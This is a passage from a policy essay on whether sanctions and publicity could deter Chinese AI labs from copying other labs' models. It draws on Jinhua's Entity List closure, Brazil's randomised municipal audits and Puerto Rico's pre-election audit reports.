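Jinhua faced closure five months after it was added to the US Entity List. Zhipu has been on the same list since January 2025 and has kept copying and releasing models. A listed AI lab still has its staff, its code and the chips in its data centres, and it can download free models to build on, whereas Jinhua needed physical equipment such as lithography machines.

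Labs also have more warning than Jinhua did. Jinhua received parts from Applied Materials as late as September 20, so its managers seem not to have prepared for a complete cutoff in October. A lab that takes the threat of sanctions seriously has time to stockpile chips.

Even bulky machines can reach a company on the US Entity List despite export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that Applied Materials had shipped, or tried to ship, about $126 million of equipment from its Korean subsidiary to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the list. AI chips are much smaller and don't need the manufacturer's engineers to install them.

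A lab's dependence shows up more slowly, when it needs to train a larger model. The best available measure of that dependence is Moonshot's forecast that losing its overseas computing could double the time between major releases. Such a delay would hurt a company in a fast market, but less than it hurt Jinhua to lose nearly all its production.

Chinese chips can't yet fully replace Nvidia's. They need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips so that an AI processor can read data fast enough. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes this memory in volume, although Huawei sells its own without saying who manufactures it. For now, this keeps the threat of losing Nvidia chips useful as a deterrent. Restricting the memory would be a poor punishment for copying, since a shortage would affect every lab that uses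 Huawei's processors, including any that had stopped copying.

A listing would therefore slow labs down, but they are probably not dependent enough for it to stop them as it stopped Jinhua.

### Brazil's audit lotteries

Each of these cases involves one thief or one country, so it's hard to know what would have happened without the penalty. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) has a much better comparison, because from 2003 the Brazilian government used public lotteries to choose towns for audits of the federal money they had spent. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two checking accounts, visiting building sites and confirming that services existed. The government then put the results online and sent them to prosecutors, the federal police and others. By February 2015 it had run 2,241 audits in 1,949 towns.

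Avis and colleagues compared towns being audited for the first time with towns that auditors had already visited. Because a lottery chose the towns, any difference should come from the earlier audit. Previously audited towns had about 8% less corruption, measured as the number of irregularities that auditors classed as moderate or severe. The number of administrative failings, such as badly completed forms, didn't fall.

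The 8% drop probably understates what the programme as a whole achieved. Both groups of towns were under the programme and faced the same chance of a new audit, so the comparison leaves out any corruption that the programme prevented in all of them. It measures only the effect of what a mayor's office learns from going through an audit.

The audits also made punishment more likely, so the result doesn't show that detection alone was enough. Legal action was 20% more likely in towns that had been audited before. Police used the reports to choose targets, and the number of mayors convicted of misconduct rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009. Some of this increase had other causes, but mayors could see that audits sometimes led to court cases.

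The model that Avis and colleagues use to explain the result makes the connection explicit. A mayor chooses how much effort, $e$, to put into stealing. The chance of legal action is $Le$, and the cost of that action is $b_0+b_1e$, so it grows with the amount of stealing. $L$ depends on the chance of an audit, $a$:

$$L=\gamma_0+\gamma_1 a.$$

Here $\gamma_0$ reflects the legal risk without an audit and $\gamma_1$ is how much an audit adds. A mayor in a second term can't run again, so he has only the law to worry about. He maximises $e-Le(b_0+b_1e)$, which gives

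$$e=\frac{1-b_0L}{2b_1L}.$$

Suppose $\gamma_0$ is 0.1, $\gamma_1$ is 0.5 and the fixed cost $b_0$ is small enough to ignore. If the chance of an audit doubles from 10% to 20%, $L$ rises from 0.15 to 0.20 and the mayor steals 25% less. But if audits never lead to legal action, $\gamma_1$ is zero. The chance of an audit then drops out of the formula, and the mayor steals the same amount whether auditors never come or come every year. Model extraction poses the same incentive problem if Anthropic can detect it but can't credibly punish it.

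Because a model can't prove its own assumption, Avis and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in corruption came from fear of legal consequences and how much from elections, where voters might remove a corrupt mayor or a mayor might behave better to keep his job. They attributed 72% to legal consequences. That share probably includes some damage to reputation, because it covers everything except elections, and a bad reputation can hurt a mayor in other ways too. The rise in legal action still makes fear of the law the most likely main cause.

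The study also checked whether mayors had just learned to hide corruption better and found no support for it. Outsiders can't yet rule out that AI labs have just learned to hide model extraction better.

News of punishment spread between towns. In towns with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced the town's own corruption by about 7.5%. The study repeats a local blog's story from 2010 that witnesses reportedly saw a mayor in Maranhão leave in a small plane when the radio announced the arrest of the mayor of the next town. Accusations against Chinese labs are also widely covered, but so far other labs have heard only of companies that kept what they took.

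Avis and colleagues used the model to estimate that raising legal costs by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%. A 10% rise in the chance of an audit would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. The 14.6% figure fits the criminologists' view that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, but these mayors already risked real penalties.

The main weakness of the comparison is that Brazilian police can arrest a Brazilian mayor, while American officials can reach a lab in China mostly through its suppliers, foreign assets and customers. The study supports adding a penalty to detection, but the right penalty for a lab may be entirely different from the one that worked on mayors.

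### Publicity just before an election

Exposure has sometimes reduced corruption without any official penalty. In Puerto Rico, the government audited towns and published the results, some shortly before an election and others shortly after. A 2015 study by Gustavo Bobonis and colleagues, as summarised by Avis and colleagues, found that corruption fell significantly in the short term in towns whose reports came out before the vote, compared with towns whose reports came out afterwards.

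Auditors had examined both groups, so the difference lay in whether voters had the report in time to use it. The government imposed no extra penalty on the first group, but it informed voters who could remove the mayor within weeks. The improvement had disappeared by later rounds of audits, perhaps because mayors no longer risked losing their jobs over the publicity once the election was over.

Hospitals in Buenos Aires are a less certain example. When the city government began circulating the prices that public hospitals paid for identical supplies, those prices fell by 15%. The comparison could embarrass purchasing managers who paid much more than other hospitals. But the city was in the middle of an anti-corruption crackdown, so the managers may also have feared for their jobs.

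Publicity could work on an AI lab in the same way if it reached people the lab needed just before they made a decision about it. Evidence of copying might matter to foreign investors just before a lab sold shares, or to a government about to award it a contract. The US agencies did not time their September 2026 advisory to any such decision, and most of its readers had none to make.

The audience also has to object to what it learns. In Puerto Rico, the missing money belonged to the voters. Moonshot's customers have a similar grievance about their files, but those who learn only that Kimi copied Claude have less reason to object, since they have been getting a better product at a lower price.
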